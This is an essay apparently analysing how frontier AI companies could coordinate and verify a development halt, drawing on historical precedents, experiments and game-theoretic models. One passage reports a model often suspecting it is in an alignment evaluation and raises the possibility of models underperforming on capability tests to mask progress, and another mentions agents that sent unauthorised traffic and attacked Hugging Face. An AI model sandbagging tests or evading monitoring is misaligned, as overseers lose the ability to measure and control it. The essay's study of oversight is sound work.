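There are good objections to the plan. A rival that would rather race even when others stop will wait for the deadline, as Washington waited through Gorbachev's halt. If AI is speeding up AI research, a six-week halt may set a company back more than six weeks, because it also misses gains it would have built on. If nobody joins the halt, others might take that as proof that coordination is hopeless. The company must also be ready to resume when it said it would, or its next deadline will carry little weight. Gorbachev, for example, extended his halt five times.

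Rivals also need to be able to verify that a halt is real. When Amodei announced his delay on 30 November, it had by his own account already begun, and outsiders had not noticed the missing training run.

Unlike Irving's proposal, Anthropic's delay will last until the company is satisfied with its own safety work, whether or not competitors join in. That makes it easier to defend in court and safer for the company, but it gives competitors less reason to respond.

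Some older proposals try to avoid the problem of who pauses first, or to choose the best moment to pause. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 about the case for a "surgical pause", in which a leader keeps its lead until stopping would do the most good, since it can use the lead only once. Amodei made a version of the same argument when he remarked that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. But a leader can always decide that the best moment has not yet come.

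Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggested in January 2025 that governments prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could approve either all of the chips or none, so no company would fall behind by stopping first. But governments would have to agree to install the system in chips years before they needed it, and competing states would have to trust the bodies that authorised the chips.

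Others think companies should not be making this decision. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself, especially on terms drafted by the leading company.

### The argument about China

Chinese developers could continue even if every American company halted. Amodei accepted this in his first essay, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. He says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A joint six-week halt would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that, and four in a row could use up most or all of a six-month lead.

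People often argue that a company that stops alone would help China catch up, but this argument is much weaker for one company than for all of them. If Anthropic halts while OpenAI and Google continue, the United States keeps nearly all of its lead, and Anthropic risks its position among American companies. China becomes the main objection only once the American companies are close to stopping together.

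One of Amodei's replies is that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China, which would extend the American lead and give American companies more time. Mowshowitz agrees that the country has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports the three chip bills Amodei recommends. Export controls could make agreement harder, though, since Chinese officials have less reason to accept limits from a government that is trying to hold their industry back.

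Amodei also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he compares such a speed limit to treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. That holds if both sides slow down, but a side that slows down alone falls further behind every month.

He ranks possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and limiting self-improving AI would be harder still (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). The order roughly matches the history of chemical weapons and nuclear tests, where governments agreed first on what they could give up with little loss and check easily.

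Sacks and other critics think Chinese developers will not slow down, whatever Americans do. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that Chinese developers were having similar doubts. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement but warned that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, but a hotline does not limit what either country's companies may train.

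## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the AI companies' promises with 12 from the historical cases. It also includes the European Union's offer on greenhouse gases before a 2009 climate summit, an offer that failed more plainly than most of the others. The column for rivals counts only the parties the speaker needed to persuade.

| Promise | Type | Rivals | Did the speaker move first? | Rivals' response and timing | Rivals' other reasons to move | Means of verification | Penalty for outsiders | Outcome |
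|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling companies, 1935 | Contract conditional on government action | Several | No | Joined for that season | Low oil prices | Oil landed in port | Norway could impose quotas at home | Output steady for a season, then rose |
| Whaling countries, 1958 | Threat to leave unless given an acceptable share | 4 | No | Agreed shares in 1962 | Whales growing scarce | Each country's own inspectors | None | Limit too high to matter; Soviet fraud |
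| US chemical weapons, 1989 | Bare conditional | 1 | No | Accord in 8 months | Had already stopped production | Planned joint inspections | None | Accord never took effect; a treaty overtook it |
| US nuclear tests, 1958 | Bare conditional with a date | 1 | No | Halt within 11 weeks | Public fear of fallout | Debris and tremors | None | Lasted until September 1961 |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Matching halt | 1 | Yes | None in 19 months | None; wanted new weapons | Tremors | None | Soviet tests resumed |
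| Soviet nuclear tests, 1991 | One-year halt with an appeal | 4 | Yes | France in 6 months, US in 12 | End of the Cold War | Tremors | None | All five stopped by 1996 |
| DuPont and CFCs, 1988 | Evidence condition | About 6 | Yes | US rivals in 5 months, German ones in 9 to 13 | New rules, campaigners | Production reports | None from DuPont | Rich countries' deadline became 1996 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Threshold clause | Dozens of countries | No | In force after 15 months | Substitutes on the way | National figures, air samples | Trade bans | Consumption down 98 per cent by 2011 |
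| Cigarette commercials, 1969 | Evidence condition (a law) | 5 | No | All stopped in January 1971 | Savings, free anti-smoking messages | Watching television | The law bound everyone | Held, but spending moved to print |
| Coupon prices, 2004 | Matching halt | 1 | Yes | No proof of acceptance | A costly price war | Customers' reports | None | Regulators barred further offers |
| Airline bag fee, 2008 | Bare conditional | 1 | No | Delta in two weeks | Already wanted the fee | Published prices | None | Both charged $15 |
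| Amazon soy, 2006 | Joint halt | Several | No, all together | Same day | Customers' threat, spare farmland | Satellites and audits | Lost customers | Held 19 years |
| EU emissions, 2009 | Bare conditional | Dozens of countries | Only on the first 20 per cent | None by 2011 | Climate damage at home | National emissions reports | None | Condition never met |
| AI companies, 2026 | Bare conditional, then single steps | At least 4 | On evaluators and one delay | OpenAI promised evaluators in hours; no joint limit | Accidents, pressure from staff | Evaluators, only just starting | None | No common limit by December |

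Rivals moved in most rows, but they nearly always had another reason to.

### The European Union's offer

In December 2008 the EU's governments confirmed they would cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries made "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed according to their means. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) quotes the full condition.

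Nobody could say exactly what would count as comparable. Two months before the Copenhagen summit, the Council of the European Union's *EU position for the Copenhagen Climate Conference* (2009) listed factors to consider but gave them no weights: a country's ability to pay, its scope for cuts, its earlier efforts, its population and its total emissions. Even the choice of starting year could change which offer looked larger. The United States was offering 17 per cent below its 2005 level, which was only 4 per cent below 1990, according to Mongabay's *Europe says US and China emission targets don't go far enough* (2009). Measured from 1990, that was a fifth of the 20 per cent cut the EU had promised unconditionally. But EU emissions had already fallen 7 per cent by 2005, so the EU's promise came to about 14 per cent below 2005, less than the American offer.

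The EU wanted the developed countries as a group to cut emissions by about 30 per cent. Before the summit their offers came to between 9 and 16.5 per cent, according to edie's *EU puts cards on table in Copenhagen run-up*. Sweden, which held the EU presidency, kept the larger cut in reserve to the end. Its environment minister, Andreas Carlgren, said he wanted to go to 30 per cent but without "releas[ing] the pressure on other parties". Andersen (2009) reported in *EU challenges US* that the Swedish prime minister, Fredrik Reinfeldt, told the summit on 18 December that the EU was using the offer as "a lever". The following May the Commission concluded that the conditions were "clearly not met".

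The EU's offer gave it little leverage. The EU produced about 11 per cent of the world's emissions in 2009, according to Agence Europe's *New Hedegaard appeal to major economies ahead of Durban*, so the extra ten points of cuts it offered amounted to little more than 1 per cent of the world total. Neither the United States nor China was likely to remake its energy supply in return for that.

The recession had meanwhile made the cuts cheaper. In 2008 the Commission expected the 20 per cent target to cost €70 billion in 2020. By 2010 it expected €48 billion, or €81 billion for the full 30 per cent, only €11 billion more than its original estimate for the smaller cut. Some ministers wanted to go ahead without the others, arguing that this would give European firms an early lead, but Italy and other countries objected, according to DW's *Climate priorities*, and the target stayed at 20 per cent.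 EU emissions were nonetheless 26 per cent below 1990 levels by 2019 and 34 per cent below in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, according to the European Environment Agency. The EU therefore made most of the cut it had been bargaining with and got nothing in return.

The EU did better at the Durban summit in December 2011. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions, had targets only until 2012. The EU said it would accept a second round of targets only if all the major economies agreed on a roadmap to a legally binding treaty. CCCEP's *EU climate leadership under test* calls the result an unexpected diplomatic success. Delegates could read the roadmap and see who had accepted it, and the expiry of the old targets gave them a deadline. The EU had also sought out developing countries that wanted the same treaty. Bäckstrand and Elgström, in *The EU's role in climate change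 negotiations*, contrast this with its isolation in Copenhagen. But the EU asked other governments only to negotiate, which is much easier than cutting emissions.

### Offers that nobody took up

A search for conditional promises will mostly find the ones that had some result. Treaties and lawsuits leave official records, while an offer that rivals ignored may survive only in an old newspaper. The table therefore probably makes these promises look more effective than they are. The bias can also run the other way among companies, because regulators might never notice a price truce that worked quietly.

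The pledges made around the Copenhagen summit are a useful check because governments recorded them before anyone knew which would succeed. Most of the developed countries' pledges depended on comparable efforts by others, according to the Third World Network, a campaign group that follows the climate talks. Only Russia, Croatia and Belarus had improved on their earlier offers, and Canada had lowered its offer.

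Sixteen months after the summit, Höhne, Hare and colleagues (2011) found in *No move to close the gap at Bangkok climate talks* that no developed country was trying to raise its target. Many governments said they would do more under a more ambitious and binding global agreement, but each was waiting for an agreement that required the others to do more first. Only Australia had put numbers on its conditions, and even those left room for interpretation. The conditional offers were also fairly small. Existing pledges would have left 2020 emissions between 10 and 14 billion tonnes too high. Even with every country's largest proposed cut and the strictest accounting, the excess would have been 8 to 12 billion.

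None of the conditional offers on that list had worked by then. Climate is an unusually hard setting for such offers, with many parties, high costs and no penalty for refusing, so an airline with one big competitor should have better odds. But the list suggests that failures like the EU's are much more common than they appear in the table.

### What made rivals follow

Five of the speakers in the table had a single rival to persuade, and three of them got the response they wanted. One explanation is that members of a small group can watch each other more easily, and each member's choice matters more to the rest. Whaling is the strongest evidence against this. Only five countries hunted in the Antarctic on any scale, yet they took four years to divide one quota. The Montreal Protocol did far better with many more members, although it helped that fewer than half a dozen companies made most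 of the CFCs.

Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing is the strongest evidence against the idea that a first move or visible breaches bring rivals into line, because seismologists could check it and the United States still kept testing. When he made much the same appeal in 1991, France and the United States stopped within a year, but by then the Cold War was ending and they had much less reason to test. These two halts are the closest thing in the historical record to an experiment, and they suggest that going first works mainly on a rival that already leans towards stopping.

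Being able to detect breaches may help more to keep a halt going than to start one. Even for keeping one going, it is not always necessary, since the Montreal Protocol survived a breach that took about six years to discover.

Penalties on countries that didn't join helped the Montreal Protocol reach almost every country. The nuclear testing halts of the 1990s are the strongest evidence that such penalties aren't always needed, because all five of the older nuclear powers stopped even though a country that tested risked little more than protests and boycotts. Stopping may have been easier there because a country that tests a bomb takes no customers from the countries that don't. A company that kept selling CFCs after its rivals stopped could have taken the whole market, and so could an AI company that kept improving its models while the others paused.

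Rivals don't need to trust each other when a government can bind them all, as Congress did with the cigarette companies. The soy moratorium is the strongest evidence against the idea that rivals need such a government. The traders ran it for 19 years, though no law required it, before state governments drove them out. A government's power also ends at its borders. Norway could force its own whalers to accept quotas in 1935, but it did not stop Norwegian owners from selling ships to Germany and Japan.

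The remaining explanation, that rivals follow when stopping is cheap or even profitable, fits the cases best. The cigarette companies stood to save money, the soy traders had plenty of older farmland to buy from, and Delta wanted to charge for bags anyway. The EU's offer is the strongest evidence against it. The Commission estimated that the extra cut would cost 0.2 per cent of GDP and that most energy-intensive industries would lose only about 1 per cent of their output, yet the EU would not make the cut alone, and its low costs did not lower anyone else's.

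After companies stop, it is also easy to assume that stopping cost them little. Electronics companies called CFC-113 indispensable until they had to replace it. The cigarette case is better evidence than most because stockbrokers had estimated the savings from a ban before the companies made their offer.

### Conditional promises in the laboratory

The rivals in these cases usually had their own reasons for what they did, so nobody can be sure what they would have done without the promise. A laboratory experiment can compare how people play the same game with and without conditional promises. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports such an experiment with 195 people, mainly students, at Heidelberg University.

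Participants played a five-person prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds in fixed, anonymous groups. Each round, a player received 10 points and either kept them or put them into a common project. Every contribution gave 6 points to each member of the group, including the contributor. A player who contributed alone ended up with 6 points instead of 10. If all five contributed, each earned 30, but a player who held out while the other four contributed earned 34.

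In some groups, players could only choose whether to contribute. In the others, they chose a condition, ranging from "contribute in any case" to "only if at least two other players contribute" to "contribute in no case". A computer then found the largest number of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions and took those contributors' points.

If all five players choose "only if all four others contribute", their conditions are met whether everyone contributes or nobody does, and the computer picks the first result. Two firms that are each waiting for the other to stop have nobody to make that choice for them. The rule also discourages holding out, because if one of the five switches to "in no case", the other four conditions fail, nobody contributes, and that player earns 10 instead of 30.

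The rates below are for the second half of the game:

| Setting | Contribution rate with conditional offers | Contribution rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Every player gains from the project, and all know it | 93 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Each player has a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing, and knows only their own position | 81 per cent | 53 per cent |

The second row includes only the players who stood to gain, because the others almost never contributed. In both settings, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

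Without conditions, contributions declined over the 20 rounds, as they usually do in such games. With conditions, they held up, and they rose when players knew one another's payoffs. The difference took several rounds to appear, so people needed practice to coordinate even though a computer enforced their promises.

Conditional offers did worse near the end of the game when players were unsure about one another. Some players tried to hold out, so the others' conditions failed and contributions collapsed across the group. A strict condition deters holdouts, but one mistake can end cooperation. A looser condition lets some players benefit without contributing. If four players each say "only if three others contribute," a fifth can contribute nothing and earn 34 points a round. The four earn 24 each, which is still more than the 10 they would earn if nobody contributed. Similarly, a halt among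 most of an industry can survive an outsider if the members still gain enough from it.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) presents the yes-or-no version. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019), players chose amounts, with offers of the form "I am willing to contribute x units if in total y units are contributed". When players knew one another's payoffs, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient, meaning that nobody could have earned more without someone else earning less. In the Heidelberg experiment with yes-or-no choices, the figure was 92 per cent. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that slowing down by degrees is harder to arrange than stopping.

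Unlike the historical cases, these experiments show that conditional offers can increase cooperation on their own. The players faced no pending law and no substitute that would soon make contributing cheaper, and their payoffs were the same with or without conditional offers. The results also include the groups that failed, so they avoid the selection problem.

Players in the Heidelberg game could not break their promises because the computer took the points, while most of the students in Charness's prisoner's dilemma broke theirs. The games also differed in other ways, but enforcement probably explains much of the gap in results. The Heidelberg conditions were also numbers that a computer could check, whereas the EU's depended on what counted as "comparable".

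Another experiment comes closer to what a government does. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm had players negotiate over a common minimum contribution. When the rules forced every player to take part, groups often came close to the best result they could have achieved together.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a similar system for real climate pledges, in which governments make binding offers that depend on what the others commit to. It notes that few countries have attached conditions to their pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement, and that most of these conditions are too vague to have much effect. The proposal is modeled on a compact among American states, which have passed laws to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once states with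 a majority of electors have joined. Each state's promise is law before the threshold is reached, whereas an AI company's promise to stop if its rivals stop is only a statement. Antitrust law makes it risky for the company to turn that statement into a contract with its rivals.

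## Verifying a halt at frontier AI companies

In the Heidelberg experiment, a computer carried out the players' promises. AI companies would have to carry out their promises themselves, so each would want evidence that the others had stopped. Four kinds of work make AI models more capable, and some are much less visible to outsiders than others.

| Work that would have to stop | What it involves | What outsiders can see |
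|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model | A big site drawing a lot of power, but not what its chips are doing |
| Capability research | Staff run many smaller experiments on algorithms, data and training methods | Almost nothing |
| Automated AI research | AI agents write code, launch experiments and interpret the results | Almost nothing, because the agents use chips much as customers do |
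| Internal use of new models | Staff and agents work with a model that the company has not released | Nothing, unless somebody inside reports it |

A large training run is hard to hide because of its size. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) would therefore need about

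10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Those chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A company that stopped only its large runs could keep improving its methods and would start its next run with better ones.

### Why a limit on training compute is not enough

Lawmakers have mostly identified the riskiest models by the number of operations used to train them. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. On 4 December 2026 it disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).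 Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

A promise to stop all training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule based on this number alone had also missed the Hugging Face attack, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

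A lower threshold would also soon go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the 10²⁵ limit after about 15 months.

Companies also get large gains from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. OpenAI's o1 model had extra training of this kind, starting from something like GPT-4o, and could think for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that its score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48 to 77 per cent with a small amount of extra computing.

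In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to go below a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures to start with, although they help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company and called the loss a good candidate for one such measure.

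Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return but raised three objections, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, the loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher on a scale of general capability (149 to 137). Second, a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

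Kaplan also wants companies to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Anthropic also worries companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train.

A complete halt would avoid disputes over how capable a model is allowed to become, but inspectors would have to find small experiments as well as large training runs.

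### What each check can show

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a regulator could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says. The regulator would have to count more than the AI companies' own chips, because those companies could rent others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. The 32,000 chips in the example above are 0.2 per cent of the world total. A chip count would show how fast a company could move if it broke its promise, but not whether it had broken it.

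**Power and network traffic.** Satellites and electricity companies can find a 45-megawatt data center, but a company's power use might hardly fall during a halt because it would still be serving customers. Network traffic inside the building is more informative. Chips that train one large model exchange results constantly, while chips that answer customers mostly send data in and out of the building. Sensors could distinguish these patterns without reading the data. They would be less effective at detecting automated research and reinforcement learning, in which models spend most of their time generating text and code, as they do for customers.

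**Logs.** In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies account for all their computing, in four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with who started it, when, on which chips, with what model, code and data, and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. It lists idle chips separately.
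3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects from the second group. A random draw picks these, and projects that use more computing are more likely to come up.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

The plan is meant for a slowdown, in which capability work might fall from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing, but it would also suit a halt. If 10 per cent of the supposedly harmless computing were capability work, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would be only 45 per cent for one sample, but 91 per cent for the samples from four reports over two months. The auditor would still have to recognise the sampled work as capability work.

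An auditor could also re-run some of the logged jobs from the recorded code and data to see whether the results match. This would expose false entries but not missing ones, so the auditor would also need the chip count. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks. If its log and its idle time add up to 31 million, it would need to explain the other 2.6 million.

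Dean and Larsen think their basic version could not withstand a company determined to evade it. They expect extra measures to limit the error to about 6 per cent. That is tolerable for a slowdown but large for a halt, because at a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 60,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what the 90-day run needs.

The companies would also have to agree on what counts as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability work than count capability work as harmless. They point out that the simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does, would also stop the safety research a halt is meant to make time for.

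Evaluators could give a company's best internal model the same tests every month, and during a halt the scores should stay flat. Flat scores are weak evidence of a halt, because a model can fail a long task when the tester gives it too little computing power to finish. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

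Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That finding concerns tests of behaviour, but if a model also did worse on capability tests when it suspected it was being tested, a company could keep making progress while its scores suggested it had stopped. Evaluators also have to know that they are testing the company's best model.

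People working inside a company are best placed to know whether it has halted. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, where they would check figures such as the share of research done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

Rivals may not learn much from the evaluators' access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carried a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts, but readers could not check its reasoning. Verifying a halt should be easier, because rivals need to know only whether the company has stopped.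 Chemical weapons inspectors similarly use instruments that show only matches to known weapons chemicals.

Embedded evaluators also have no power to stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that today they can look and warn, but the company still decides.

Employees can reveal a project that appears in no log, and a company would find it hard to run a large one without many of them knowing. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from a defector, but AI researchers might speak up much sooner, because they change employers often and many already say they want a slower pace.

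Employees who report breaches of a halt would need protection. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but an employee at any AI company who noticed a breach would now have reason to hesitate before reporting it. A halt agreement would need to name the people staff may contact and forbid companies to punish staff for contacting them.

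These checks work best together. An auditor can use a count of the chips to work out how many hours the log should contain, and an evaluator or employee can say whether the log describes what people are really doing. Even so, people can notice something odd without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 from the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The delay was about two months, even though the traffic was on the company's own network and nobody at the company was trying to hide anything.

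### How quickly a breach must come to light

Whether two months is fast enough depends on how long a cheat needs to get ahead. Gan (2026) works this out in *Agreements Have a Clock* for two rival countries that both pause when one is some months behind the other.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes. The leader stays halted until it discovers this, after a detection lag *D*, and then needs some further time *ℓ* to restart. If the agreed halt has only *R* months left and ends before that, the leader restarts then. It is still ahead when it restarts only if the follower has not yet caught up, which takes *T* months:

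min(*D* + *ℓ*, *R*) < *T*

Gan treats breakout as catching up with the halted leader. In a long halt, *R* does not matter, so detection and response together must take less time than catching up.

The follower gains ground in two ways. Its own research closes an amount *a* of the gap each month. It also learns from the leader's work, which closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap *G* remains. The gap therefore shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month, and it reaches zero after

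*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Gan considers a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Catching up takes more than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. These figures imply that *δG*/*a* is about 3.9 and *δ* is about 0.13.

The margin shrinks because both countries keep acquiring chips during the halt. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research speed doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. If both countries keep their word for a year, the gap *G* stays the same but *a* doubles, which halves *δG*/*a* to 1.95 and cuts *T* to about 8.2 months. After two years, *T* is about 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives slightly longer times. It also covers a follower that is six months behind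 but has as much computing power as the leader.

| When the follower secretly resumes | Months to catch up, with less computing power | Months to catch up, with equal computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the halt | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| After 12 months | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| After 24 months | 5.7 | 1.2 |

Suppose inspectors take four months to find a secret programme and the leader takes two months to restart. Those six months are short enough for the leader to stay ahead if the weaker follower resumed in secret at the start of the halt or a year into it, but too long if it resumed after two years. If inspectors needed nine months, the leader would still be safe at the start, but a follower that resumed after a year would have overtaken it by the time they found the programme. In both cases the leader becomes less safe as the halt goes on, even though the inspectors are no slower and the visible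 gap between the two countries stays the same.

American AI companies are probably closer to the right-hand column, since they have similar resources and are rarely more than a few months apart. A lag of two months, like OpenAI's, would be short enough at the start of a halt but only barely short enough after a year, even without counting the time needed to restart. If the companies are exactly level, whichever one cheats takes the lead at once, and what matters is how large a lead is decisive.

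Evidence on the growth of computing power roughly supports Gan's assumption. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. Spending that grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's does, doubles every six months, though spending is not quite the same as computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If computing power doubled every three months instead, the margin would shrink much faster. A halt that also stopped companies from adding chips would keep *T* constant in the model, but it would be expensive because companies use the same chips to serve customers.

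Inspections do not have to catch every cheat to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both sides keep to the halt, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody notices in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes. Cheating does not pay if the chance *p* of timely detection satisfies

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* ≤ 2.5,

which means *p* of about 32 per cent or more. A cheat would still have a 68 per cent chance of success, so the deterrent depends heavily on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration.

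As the catch-up time shrinks, the two countries have to detect cheating faster, and inspections cost more. In the example, after about 19 months inspections cost more than either country gains from the halt. Halving the cost extends that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the halt never starts. If both countries also agree to do the same amount of safety research, the halt is worth more to each, and the 19 months become about 25. These dates depend on the example's invented payoffs, but the gap between the halt's value and the cost of inspections would shrink for the same reason under other payoffs.

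### What one company's restraint achieves

In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies in one country racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months, whereas under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, the companies would take 69 months.

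Each company races because it gets the whole benefit of a better chance at the commercial prize but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe with companies at full speed, competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two methods of calculation. When the assumed chance is 25 per cent, the share is 44 per cent.

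If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry is much less safe than under a common rule. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which requires audits but does not limit the pace, and finds that it would not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the risk by making companies put more resources into safety. But even if every company devoted a quarter of its computing to safety, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under the common rule.

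Gan fitted the model so that racing companies would take 18 months, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model therefore cannot show that real companies are racing this hard, but it does suggest that a company acting alone should expect a partial response at best.

### The published schemes

Several groups have drafted more detailed plans for a common halt. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, ties a halt to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon. If a company's model fails, the company stops developing and deploying that model and similar ones, and tells the other companies. They also stop work on similar models, and nobody publishes related research. Work resumes once the danger is understood and the safeguards are good enough.

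Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of a plan for AI companies to pause when a model fails safety tests: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among companies, a single auditor that tests every company's models, and a legal duty. The shared auditor could reduce the antitrust risk, since competitors would not have to contact one another. As with DuPont's pledge, stopping depends on evidence, but somebody other than the company could judge that evidence. The main gap is that Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail.

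*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. MIRI believes that building AI smarter than humans with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

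At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold but five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Chips spread over many small sites could do more, so the plan also relies on intelligence agencies, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to improve, so they would also restrict some AI research. Those restrictions are the hardest part to verify, since researchers can work on ideas with few chips or none.

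Gan's paper on the timing of agreements discusses Plan A, another proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt in 2035 and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and training would happen only in audited data centres. A five-year halt is more than three times the 19 months in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper inspections or some way to slow the growth of computing.

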